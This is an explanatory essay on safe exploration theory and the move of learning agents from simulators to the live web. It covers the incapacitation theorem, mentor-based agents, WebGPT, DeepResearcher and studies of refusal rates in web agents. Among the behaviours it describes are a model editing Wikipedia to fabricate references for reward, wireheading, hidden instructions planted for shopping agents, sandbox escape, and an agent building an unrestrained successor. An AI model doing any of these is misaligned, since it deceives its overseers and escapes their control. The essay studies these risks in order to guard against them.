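*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. An entropy-seeking agent looks for observations that it considers improbable. It maximises the expected value of −log ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability it gives to observation e, averaged over all the environments it considers possible. An information-seeking agent maximises the information it gains about which environment it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two definitions coincide when nothing in the environment is random.

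Entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents respond differently to randomness, because only the entropy-seeking agent has the noisy TV problem. Suppose an agent can watch a screen that it knows shows one of 1,024 pictures at random, or open a door behind which it expects a red or blue wall with equal probability. The screen has an entropy of 10 bits and the door 1 bit, so the entropy-seeking agent watches the screen and keeps watching it. The information-seeking agent opens the door, because it expects 1 bit of information from the door and none from the screen. *AIXIjs* (2017) tested this in a grid world with a source of noise next to the agent's starting position. Two kinds of entropy-seeking agent watched the noise constantly and did not explore, while the information-seeking agent ignored it.

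Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, showed that the information-seeking agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This makes sense if a trap leaves the agent with nothing more to learn, but an agent can only avoid traps that it has some reason to expect. Knowledge as a goal may also prevent wireheading, in which some advanced agents would take control of their own reward signal instead of earning the reward. In the MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau argued that a knowledge-seeking agent would not do this, because it cannot fake knowledge by manipulating the environment.

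### Using information gain to decide when to explore

A pure knowledge-seeking agent only gathers information. Two later agents, BayesExp and Inq, pursue an ordinary reward and use expected information gain to decide when to explore instead.

BayesExp compares the most information it could expect to gain with a threshold that falls towards zero over time. If the expected gain is above the threshold, it explores for a stretch of steps. Otherwise it takes one step towards reward and checks again.

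Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, comes from Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. It considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length, since some discoveries need many exploratory actions in a row. At each step it continues a given expedition of m steps with probability

ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · V_IG }

where V_IG is the information it expects from the expedition and η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities of all the expeditions from adding up to more than 1. Inq does not commit itself to finishing an expedition. It decides afresh at every step, so that long expeditions cannot keep dragging down its reward.

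Both agents start with a finite amount of uncertainty, so they have only a finite amount to learn, and they explore less and less. Simpler methods do not work here. For example, an ε-greedy agent whose rate of random actions falls as 1/t may never notice something that occurs in its environment only at ever longer intervals.

### Two definitions of eventually optimal

The theorem concerns agents with a particular guarantee. Write V^π(hₜ) for the value of policy π after the history hₜ, meaning its expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write V*(hₜ) for the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

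V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of this gap over time goes to zero:

(1/t) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ [V*(hₖ) − V^π(hₖ)] → 0.

Cohen and colleagues explain the difference between strong and weak optimality with two levers, one of which pays out two times in three and the other one time in three. For a strongly optimal agent, the probability of pulling the better lever must approach 1. A weakly optimal agent can keep returning to the worse lever forever, as long as the share of time it spends there approaches zero. Inq meets the strong definition if it does not become more and more far-sighted with age, and BayesExp meets the weak one.

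How the agent got to where it is doesn't matter under either definition. An agent at the bottom of a pit, where every action earns no reward, is behaving optimally, because the best possible policy would earn none there either. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent that has fallen into Hell then counts as a success. Cohen and colleagues are aware that asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret. They consider their result more substantial because even this weaker requirement turns out to be dangerous.

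### The theorem and its proof

The theorem requires what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, which rules out permanent near-maximal reward. Formally, the upper limit of V^π(hₜ) in the true environment is below 1. An agent that had secured such reward could stop exploring because it would have nothing left to gain. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as this doesn't fill nearly all of the future that the agent cares about.

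For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event E, the theorem states that

P(E happens, or E becomes inaccessible) = 1.

An event E remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps coming up in which a fixed plan, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause E with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. Otherwise, E has become inaccessible. The theorem for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker because it also requires the situation to take up a positive share of the agent's time.

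The paper's title comes from the case where E is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent that can no longer destroy itself by any means has lost a great deal of ordinary ability, and they call it incapacitated. They compare this to psychiatric hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

The proof rests on a lemma that they call "Try Everything". It says that the agent will carry out every computable plan, from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring, infinitely many times. The argument is by contradiction:

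1. Suppose that the agent has tried some plan exactly 20 times and will never try it again, although the situation that calls for it keeps coming up.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the 21st try, after which every reward is the maximum. A program could simulate this environment too, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it.
3. The agent never makes the 21st try, so it has exactly the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
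4. In the second environment, the best policy is to try the plan once more, which has a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1. The gap between them never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.

The number 20 is arbitrary, so the agent can never stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues write that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He did not think it likely and did not try it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

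If a plan causes a disaster with probability ε each time, the chance of avoiding disaster over n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With a 0.1% chance of disaster per try, an agent has about a 90% chance of avoiding one over 100 tries, 37% over 1,000 and 0.7% over 5,000.

This calculation depends on ε being fixed. If the risk instead fell with the square of the number of tries, from 0.1% to 0.025% to 0.011% and so on, the agent would have about a 99.8% chance of escaping the danger even over infinitely many tries. The theorem would still hold, because a danger that fades away counts as inaccessible. "Incapacitated" therefore covers some situations in which nothing bad has happened to the agent.

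### What the theorem leaves open

No agent in practical use has the guarantee that the theorem requires. AIXI doesn't have it either, and may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent initially thinks it equally likely that the date will come or never come. At the start, trying the second action once is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.5875 against 0.5. If the agent first tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the date is still to come at 1 in 103. The expected value of another try is then less than 0.46, so the agent gives up, and it will never find out if the date was step 101. Given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable.

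The theorem also doesn't specify how long "eventually" is, and for Inq it could be very long. At each step, the formula gives a ten-step expedition a probability of at most 1 in 1,100. Inq has to choose the expedition ten times in a row to finish it, which has a probability below 1 in 10³⁰. Inq could take the same ten actions in other ways, but a proof about infinite time is of little use for predicting what an agent will do in a week.

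The paper's title refers to harm to the agent, but the theorem covers any event, including serious injury to a bystander, if the agent keeps having a real chance of causing it. The theorem does not determine whether such an injury will occur or become inaccessible. A designer would want it to become inaccessible, and an effective barrier would ensure that. The practical lesson is narrower than the title suggests. If an agent tries everything, a developer cannot leave it able to cause a disaster and expect it to learn to avoid doing so.

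Cohen and colleagues still regard the problem as fundamental, mainly because their setting is so general. The real world is neither small nor fully observable, and their proof covers any agent that needs to be prepared for every computable environment. If the result held only for small, fully observable worlds, we might expect the difficulty to fade as AI improves, as they suggest self-driving car crashes will. But greater intelligence doesn't help with a question that only a dangerous experiment can answer. They also warn that an algorithm that makes the ergodic assumption, which treats all mistakes as reversible, may fail catastrophically because it was built to disregard catastrophe, whereas one that assumes normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse when the noise is a little different.

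These arguments are persuasive about guarantees but less so about agents, because a designer can give up the guarantee, as Cohen and colleagues go on to do.

### Mentee

Their alternative, an agent called Mentee, never explores by itself. It follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, which may be a person or a program that people already trust. The probability of handing over control depends on how much Mentee expects to learn from watching, both about the environment and about the mentor's policy. Inq uses a similar rule but does the exploring itself.

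Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, again for an agent that doesn't become ever more far-sighted. With probability 1:

- the probability that Mentee hands over to the mentor goes to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn;
- Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, so that the lower limit of V^Mentee(hₜ) − V^mentor(hₜ) is at least 0.

An approximate version of Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start had a 75% chance of giving a reward of 1. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents (Inq, BayesExp and one based on Thompson sampling), which explored until they fell into traps.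 Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

The result is encouraging, but the test favored Mentee because its mentor had perfect information about the only danger in the grid, which few human supervisors have. Cohen and colleagues say the approach depends entirely on finding a mentor who can be trusted not to cause the disaster in question, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. They also don't claim that Mentee is safe overall. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it could still cause a disaster while pursuing reward if its beliefs about an unfamiliar situation were wrong.

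Cohen and colleagues accept that letting the mentor veto dangerous actions would be better where the mentor can recognise the danger. They worry that a mentor may stay out of trouble only because some complicated sequence of actions would never occur to it, and so may not recognise that sequence as dangerous when an agent proposes it.

### Later results on asking for help

Later work has tried to quantify how much help an agent needs. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) defined each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and had the agent maximise the product of these payoffs. They found that, in general, any algorithm either asks its mentor for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an algorithm could learn in a world without catastrophes,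 an agent can also learn it where catastrophes are possible, while asking for help less and less often.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. They compare the agent with a mentor that starts from the same place and goes through its own sequence of states, so an agent that falls into a pit no longer counts as a success. Their algorithm asks for help whenever the current state is unlike any it has encountered. Its average regret per step and its rate of asking both go to zero.

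The proof assumes that what an agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and its guarantee weakens quickly as states take more numbers to describe. With n numbers per state, the bound on total regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10.

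*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes the agent pessimistic about novelty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, where L is a large number. In familiar circumstances, experience has taught it that such a loss is very unlikely. When something happens for the first time, it cannot rule out an environment that behaved normally until that moment and will now give a reward of −L forever. This imagined hell deters the agent from trying new things, whereas in the "Try Everything" argument an imagined heaven after the next try keeps it exploring.

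The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If it gives probability p to permanent loss, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so with L = 999 a probability of 0.2% is enough to make it hand over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent's own reward-seeking policy will never cause a given event unless a mentor has caused it first. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event, so events that are harder to describe need a larger L, which makes the agent hand over more readily.

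The agent also turns to its mentors at random times to learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it does so less and less often and comes to match its best mentor, with total regret that grows only a little faster than T^(2/3). But with a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in their proof would still have mentors choosing roughly 70% of the actions around the millionth step and a quarter around the billionth. They chose this schedule to make the proof work, and a practical version would presumably use a different one.

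Ebtekar and Cohen list other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly, and there are no experiments yet. The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it cannot be the first to achieve a success that is easy to describe but beyond its mentors. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

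## What changes when an agent moves from a bounded environment to the internet?

Researchers could clear the traps in Mentee's grid by restarting the program, but a restart can't undo an email that an agent has sent to a stranger. The ability to reset is one of seven properties that developers can lose when they connect an agent to a live network. The table illustrates each property with an invented example about a shopping agent that moves from a simulated store like WebShop to real stores.

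| Property | Simulated store | Real stores |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | A restart puts every item back on the shelf. | The last seat on a flight stays sold. |
| Known contents | The researchers can list every product. | Prices and stock change between two visits. |
| Fixed set of actions | The agent can search, click and buy. | A new page may have a discount-code box, a live chat or a file upload. |
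| Outsiders affected | Nobody packs a parcel. | A seller ships the goods and pays for the return. |
| Hostile content | The researchers checked every product description. | A seller hides an instruction for shopping agents to buy its product. |
| Persistence of effects | The order disappears when the episode ends. | The account, the saved card and the debt outlast the run. |
| Reach of the reward | No click can alter the program that scores the purchase. | An agent rewarded for buying highly rated goods can post ratings. |

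Without a reset, the environment is no longer ergodic, so the theoretical results about irreversible mistakes become relevant. The last row may matter most for an agent that is still learning, because if it reaches the source of its reward once by accident, it can learn to do so habitually. An open set of actions makes such accidents more likely. Researchers could consider each of the four actions in the nine-room maze, but nobody can list in advance every button on every page a live agent might open.

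### Steps between a simulator and the open web

Developers do not have to give up all seven properties at once. They can move an agent from a simulator to the open web in steps:

1. Simulator. The researchers program the whole environment, as with the video games and grid worlds in earlier experiments.
2. Self-hosted copy. The researchers run copies of websites, or a stored collection of pages, on machines they control. The pages look real, and a restart still undoes everything.
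3. Read-only live web. The agent searches and reads real pages but has no intended way to change them. It now meets hostile text and pages that change from day to day.
4. Live web with writing. The agent submits forms, sends messages or buys things. OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 product that used a web browser on its customers' behalf, belongs here.
5. Persistent deployment with memory. The agent keeps its access and carries information from one session to the next, so a misleading page it read in March may still affect what it does in June.

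Most agents that learn to search by reinforcement learning are on the first three steps. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) lists Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ZeroSearch among those trained on static or simulated web data, and DeepResearcher, ASearcher and WebSailor among those trained on the live web.

### What WebGPT could do

An early dispute about the third step concerned WebGPT. In 2021, OpenAI fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, lists every command the model had. The model could send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, follow a link, find text on a page, quote a passage, scroll, go back, and stop. The browser ignored anything else the model wrote, so it could not fill in a form or visit an address it had made up.

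WebGPT first learned from about 6,000 human demonstrations. The team then collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, and trained a reward model to predict those choices. Some versions of WebGPT used reinforcement learning to raise their reward model scores. The best version, which did not use reinforcement learning, wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. WebGPT had live access to the web during and after training.

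Nakano and colleagues describe how a model with slightly more access than WebGPT, such as the ability to submit forms, could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. The model could stumble across this behaviour without a human demonstration or a curiosity reward, and the researchers expected reinforcement learning to then strengthen it. People judged WebGPT's answers partly by their references, so a model that could change the references could also change its reward.

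Even a model that only reads can change things on the websites it visits. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of WebGPT that following existing links "can have side-effects". A browser normally follows a link by sending a GET request, which under web standards should only fetch a page. Changes are supposed to go through other requests, such as the POST requests used to submit many forms. Many websites break this rule, so an ordinary link may log a user out, delete a file or cancel a subscription. An agent that is not logged in to anything can do less damage this way, but some links, such as those to unsubscribe from a mailing list, work without a login.

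OpenAI listed web access during training as a new risk, separate from the risks of releasing the model. It judged from its experience with GPT-3 that the model was nowhere near capable of dangerously exploiting the side effects of that access. Nakano and colleagues also called the risk very low, mainly because the browser offered no direct way to edit anything. They accepted that a capable enough system might find a way to extend its own access. They concluded that the more capable a model is, the heavier the burden of proof should be on anyone who wants to connect it to the web, "even at train time". To catch exploitative behaviour early, they suggested tripwire tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave while its developers watch.

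### The dispute over WebGPT

Jacob Hilton, one of the project's leaders, defended this kind of research in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, which proposes building truthful language models as practice for making much more powerful AI do what people want. He considered the objection that such work would let AI "out of the box" by encouraging research on models that interact with the outside world. He took the concern seriously but thought the case for it was weak.

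He first argued that a more capable model needs less access to cause harm, so restrictions have to be severe to make much difference to safety, and severe restrictions greatly hinder research. He also argued that early experiments reveal risks while the potential harm is small and give organisations practice in evaluating them. If web access did prove to be a problem, he said, researchers could pursue truthful AI in ways that involve less of it.

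Hilton said developers should think carefully before training models on tasks that actually require real-world side effects, though he did not say they should never do it. WebGPT's task did not require side effects, since a model can answer a question well by reading alone.

Critics in the AI safety community objected to the direction in which WebGPT was taking the field, though they did not expect GPT-3 itself to do damage with a browser. In their view, reinforcement learning through a browser rewards a model for acting effectively in a place where many side effects are permanent and people can hardly supervise it. They expected other researchers to follow OpenAI's example, and they wanted strong safeguards and a clear statement that such research should end fairly soon. They thought Hilton's first argument supported the opposite conclusion. If a capable model can do great harm with little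 access, developers have more reason to restrict access, even if that requires large sacrifices. The critics also saw some value in partial restrictions, because less contact with the outside world gives a model fewer chances to learn how to manipulate people.

Defenders of WebGPT replied that web access adds little danger compared with a model's intelligence. They argued that a developer who withholds the web may have to build a smarter model to do the same work, and may then depend on that model staying contained. They also pointed out that WebGPT was rewarded based on human judgements of its answers, not on long-term consequences on the internet.

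The point about human judgements is correct, but the Wikipedia example shows that they offer limited protection. WebGPT's safety depended more on its short list of commands and GPT-3's weakness.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether danger comes mainly from access or from intelligence, and the answer may change as models improve. Hilton considered the argument that restrictions would be most useful, and a habit of open access most harmful, during a period when AI can cause serious damage but cannot yet escape a sandbox. He was not persuaded, though he was interested in hearing a stronger version. It is hard to know how long such a period would last, and several sandboxes had already failed by 2026.

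### Learning from the live web since WebGPT

Li, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Internet Explorer*, built an agent that chose its own web searches in order to learn. They gave it a small collection of unlabelled images, such as photographs of pets, and it looked for other images that would help it represent these better. It repeated a cycle:

1. It picked concepts from a dictionary of 146,347 nouns, usually added a descriptive word from a language model (to make "baby duck", for example), and searched Google Images.
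2. It downloaded the first 100 results of each search and trained on them.
3. It scored each image by its average similarity to the 15 most similar images in the original collection.
4. It used the scores to predict how useful other concepts would be, and chose its next searches accordingly.

The agent scored each concept it had not yet tried as μ + σ, where μ is the concept's predicted usefulness and σ is the uncertainty of that prediction. An untried concept with a μ of 0.4 and a σ of 0.3 scores 0.7, so it ranks above one the agent already knows to be worth 0.6. The σ term works much like a curiosity reward, although it only affects which search comes next.

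Over 30 to 40 hours on a single graphics processor, the agent made more than 10,000 searches and downloaded over a million images for each collection. Only 0.3% of the nouns referred to cats, dogs or their wild relatives, yet by the third round most of the downloaded images were relevant to the pets. A simple classifier that used the agent's image features identified breeds correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.3% before the searches and 85.6% after randomly chosen searches.

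Li and colleagues also tried scoring images by the model's training error, but this favoured noisy images unrelated to the collection, which is the noisy TV problem on the live web.

Internet Explorer combined a bonus for uncertainty, live internet access and weights that kept changing. It had little room to do harm because it had no write access and could only run searches built from a fixed list of nouns. Li and colleagues contrast it with an older system, NELL. Starting in 2010, NELL continually gathered text from web pages and stored what it learned, and a person periodically corrected it. NELL had lasting memory (the fifth step) without write access (the fourth), so systems do not always take the steps in order.

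Reinforcement learning on live search became common among language-model agents in 2025. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to answer questions by searching the web and reading what it found. The reward was −1 if the output had the wrong format, and otherwise a score between 0 and 1 based on how many words the answer shared with the correct one. The agent got no reward for novelty, so any searching it learned was a means to a higher-scoring answer.

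The engineering problems show that even a read-only agent affects outsiders. Training made the agent attempt each question several times, which could set off thousands of searches and page requests at once (4,096 in one example). Zheng and colleagues spread the requests over 50 servers. Some websites defended themselves against automated visitors by returning irrelevant content or nothing at all, and the training system responded by retrying. Zheng and colleagues treat these defences as a technical obstacle, but they were also a way for website owners to turn visitors away. The system also stored search results for a set period, such as seven days, and reused them for identical queries. This saved money and kept the results of those queries temporarily stable, as they would be in a bounded environment.

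DeepResearcher, which trained on the live web, scored up to 7.2 points higher than agents trained by reinforcement learning on fixed collections of text. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* also reports that agents trained on the live web consistently did better than those trained on static or simulated data. But the agents it compares also differ in other ways, such as training length (34 steps for DeepResearcher and 320 for the paper's own agent), so live access may not explain the whole gap.

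Some researchers still train agents on a stored copy of the web. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) used one because it is reproducible and sandboxed, and gave the agent live search only after training, to test whether its skills would transfer.

Hilton draws the line at real side effects, but that line has become harder to hold because people used Operator for its side effects, such as submitting a form or booking a table. A developer can respect the line by training an agent on copies of websites and connecting only the finished product to real ones, but the agent then takes its first irreversible action when a customer is using it.

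### Does reading the web weaken an agent's refusals?

The workshop paper *Safety Devolution in AI Agents* (Yu and Papakyriakopoulos, 2025) reported that language models refuse fewer unsafe requests when they can look things up, an effect it called "safety devolution". The full study, *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), tested five models: GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered on its own, as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and as two agents that could search the open web, built with the software frameworks Agno and AutoGen.

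The tests included questions that invite stereotypes, requests for discriminatory content, 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmful tasks for web agents. Another language model graded the responses, and its judgements of refusals agreed well with human ones on a small sample. The table shows refusal rates averaged over the five models, calculated from the study's results.

| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web (Agno) | Open web (AutoGen) |
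|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype questions | 90% | 70% | 63% | 65% |
| Discriminatory requests | 75% | 53% | 52% | 50% |
| Unsafe prompts | 97% | 80% | 78% | 83% |
| Harmful web tasks | 84% | 63% | 61% | 60% |

Most of the fall in refusals came with access to Wikipedia, a relatively safe source. All five models refused less often with Wikipedia than without it on all four tests. Moving from Wikipedia to the open web made much less difference. Within the Agno framework, refusals fell in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and test, rose in 7 and stayed the same in 1. The study therefore gives good evidence that turning these models into agents weakened their refusals, but only weak evidence that a wider network weakens them further.

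Further tests by Yu and colleagues support the same conclusion. With one model, a single retrieved document caused most of the change, and retrieving more documents or more relevant ones had little further effect. On 250 harmless prompts, web access made no significant difference to the safety of the answers. They suggest that an agent may come to treat its job as summarising information instead of judging requests, or that the instruction to search and answer may override safety training. They did not test a model with the agent's instructions but no documents, which would help to separate these explanations. Adding safety instructions raised the Agno web agents' average refusal rate from 63% to 72%, still well below the 87% of the models on their own.

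*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) notes that agents may comply with harmful requests that the same model would refuse in a chat, and that it is still unclear which part of an agent's context is responsible. The paper looks for the cause in the model's internal activity. The difference between a model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones gives a "refusal direction", and how far a new input moves the model in that direction gives a refusal score. Researchers can then change one part of the context at a time and see which part lowers the score.

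Model size may also matter more than Yu and colleagues suggest. They tested Gemma, a family of open models, at four sizes and emphasise that a gap between model and agent remained at each, but the gap was considerably smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. On the unsafe prompts, the smallest refused 99% of the time alone and 68% with Wikipedia, while the largest (27 billion parameters) refused 100% and 94%. On the harmful web tasks, the gap narrowed from 58 percentage points to 21. Operator refused only 79% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 97% for the baseline model without tools, but it was a separate commercial product and may have differed from the baseline in ways other than its autonomy.

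The study covers only short interactions in English, and Yu and colleagues say that long deployments and changing web environments need separate study. The agents did not keep learning, and in the main experiments they only retrieved information. The results therefore apply mostly to the third step, reading the live web.

### What good behaviour in a bounded setting can show

Suppose a shopping agent completes 1,000 runs in a simulated store without doing any harm. If the runs are independent, its true rate of harm could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful sessions in a million, since the upper limit after n clean runs is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Even this limit applies only if real sessions resemble the simulated ones, and real stores differ from the simulation in all seven properties.

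The main weakness is that the test made some kinds of harm impossible, and more runs would not fix that. WebGPT had no way to edit Wikipedia, so its never having done so doesn't show what it would have done if it could.

An agent may also learn habits that make sense only when its actions have no lasting effects. If returns cost nothing in a simulated store, the agent may learn to order three versions of everything and send two back. Pathak and colleagues' agents carried habits from one map to another, and a shopping agent could carry this habit into its dealings with real sellers. Harmful behaviour in a bounded setting is more informative than good behaviour, because one clear case shows that the agent is capable of it.

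Better tests would give agents the opportunities that current tests lack. For example, researchers could give an agent an editable copy of Wikipedia, reward it for well-referenced answers, and count how often it changes its own sources. This would be a tripwire test of the kind Nakano and colleagues suggested, and it would not require a live network. To check how well results from a copy apply to the live web, researchers could run the same tasks on both, block every attempt to write, and compare the attempts. If the attempts match, researchers would have some reason to trust the copy for other tests.

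Developers can also test the connection itself. Checking that the browser blocks every web form gives some assurance regardless of what the agent has learned, but a more capable agent might still find a flaw in the browser that the test missed.

Supporters of live access can reply that a copy leaves out much of what makes the web difficult. Zheng and colleagues describe fixed collections of text as highly sanitised, because researchers assume that the collection contains every answer. On the real web, the answer may be out of date or missing, and the agent has to cope with irrelevant results and badly structured pages. Developers who test only on copies may not discover an agent's weaknesses until people are using it. Hilton's argument for finding problems while the stakes are low also favours some live testing.

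Reading live web pages provides most of the realism of the internet, but much of the lasting harm to outsiders would come from what an agent sends. Researchers can therefore let an agent read real pages while redirecting its forms, messages and orders to a simulated recipient. This is imperfect because some links trigger changes as soon as an agent follows them. The simulated recipient also has to respond as a real person or website would, which becomes harder as the exchange gets longer.

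## Does a safety test stay valid while an agent keeps learning?

A safety test measures an agent at the time of the test. If developers then freeze the agent's weights and give it no lasting memory, people use the same agent that passed. An agent that keeps learning changes after the test, and those changes may affect the behaviour that was tested. Theorists have studied this problem in open-ended systems, which keep producing things that are new but learnable. Other researchers have tested language-model agents before and after a period of learning, and safety usually got worse. In most of these experiments, though, the model's weights stayed the same and only the text or code around it changed.

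### Three levels of goals

Most machine learning is directed search, in which designers write down a formula for what they want and an algorithm optimises it. In open-ended search, designers set up conditions from which they hope useful things will emerge, as intelligence did from biological evolution. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three levels of goals in such a system:

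- The ideal objective is what the designers really want, which normally includes avoiding harm.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards in practice.
- The agent incentives are the drives that the resulting agents acquire, if those agents can learn for themselves.

The main example imagines that evolution's ideal objective was to produce beneficial intelligence, although its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce. Humans developed incentives of their own, such as hunger and sexual desire, which helped their ancestors reproduce but are no longer closely tied to reproduction. People use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

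The same levels appear in the maze with a television. The designers wanted the agent to reach the goal but rewarded it for prediction error, so it stopped to change channels. The habit of walking down corridors, which Pathak and colleagues' agents carried to a new map, belongs to the level of agent incentives. A safety test observes behaviour, which depends on the agent incentives. These can change as the agent keeps learning, even if the designers don't change the explicit incentives.

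Ecoffet and colleagues argue that such gaps can be valuable, since nearly everything of moral worth in human life, including love, justice and creativity, exists because people outgrew the goal of reproduction. Much AI safety research aims to prevent this kind of divergence because a powerful agent might pursue a slightly wrong goal to extremes. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore see a tension between creativity and control, which they illustrate with two societies that each want to develop a certain technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, so they progress quickly but may also discover new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and share, which greatly slows them down.

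People approve of how evolution turned out because they are the agents that broke free. The designers of an open-ended AI would be in evolution's position and might not share the values their agents arrived at, so the example of evolution is less reassuring for them.

It is also unclear how well designers could predict where an open-ended search will lead. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution started over, it would probably not produce human-level intelligence again. Ecoffet and colleagues consider the evidence from isolated continents and laboratory evolution too mixed to settle the matter.

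### Novelty and learnability as formulas

Hughes and colleagues define novelty and learnability through an observer's predictions, and Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the same definitions to safety. Write L(t, T) for the average error that an observer makes in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. A system shows novelty if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T* with

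L(t, T*) > L(t, T).

An observer who stops watching will therefore always find some later output harder to predict. The system is learnable if, for all t < t′ < T,

L(t′, T) < L(t, T),

which means that seeing more outputs always helps.

The formula L(t, T) = T − t meets both conditions. It might describe an endless textbook whose chapters build on one another. A reader who has finished chapter 3 has an error of 2 when predicting chapter 5 and 7 when predicting chapter 10. After the reader finishes chapter 8, the error for chapter 10 falls to 2. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels is not learnable, because watching the old channels does not help predict the next one.

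Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that the large general-purpose models of the time were not open-ended. Each had learned from a fixed dataset, so an observer who could model that dataset would eventually stop being surprised by the model's outputs. They noted that regularly retraining a model on new data, including records of its own interactions, weakens this argument.

They expect open-ended systems that act on their environment immediately to be more dangerous, and they consider it critical to understand the dangers as AI systems are deployed and keep learning in the real world. They describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and hope that methods for safe exploration will help to control it. A system could keep running after its outputs become too complex for people to understand, but they point out that it would no longer be learnable for human observers, and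 so no longer open-ended for them.

### How a safety certificate can expire

Sheth and colleagues add a measure of harm to these definitions. Let h(T) be the harm that output T would cause, and let Mₜ be the observer's model of the system after t outputs. The estimated risk of output T is then

R(t, T) = E[h(T) | Mₜ],

and the output is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a limit ε. The safety certificate fails over time if there are t < T < T* such that

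R(t, T) ≤ ε and R(t, T*) > ε.

A tester can vouch for one of the agent's future outputs but not for a later one. Suppose the estimated risk starts at zero and rises by 0.002 with each output, and the limit is 0.01. The test result then covers only the next five outputs. If each new test brings the estimate back to zero, testing after every five outputs keeps the estimate within the limit.

The condition describes something that can happen, not how often it happens. It also doesn't follow from novelty and learnability. AlphaGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is one of Hughes and colleagues' examples of an open-ended system. It kept finding strategies that surprised professionals, and people could improve by studying them. But Go moves can't injure anyone, so a safety test of AlphaGo would stay valid however much it learned.

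Sheth and colleagues write a second version of the condition that replaces harm with a measure of how badly an output fits human values. They acknowledge that this version cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone, because it needs a separate notion of alignment with human values. The first version cannot be derived from them alone either, because it needs the function h.

Both risk estimates in the condition use the tester's knowledge at time t, so the condition describes a tester who already expects a later output to be too risky. A more worrying case is a tester who wrongly expects a later output to be safe. To describe that case, the condition would have to compare the estimate R(t, T*) with the harm that actually follows, h(T*).

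Learnability helps testers somewhat, because a learnable system becomes easier to predict as they see more of it. This is a reason to test repeatedly rather than only once before release.

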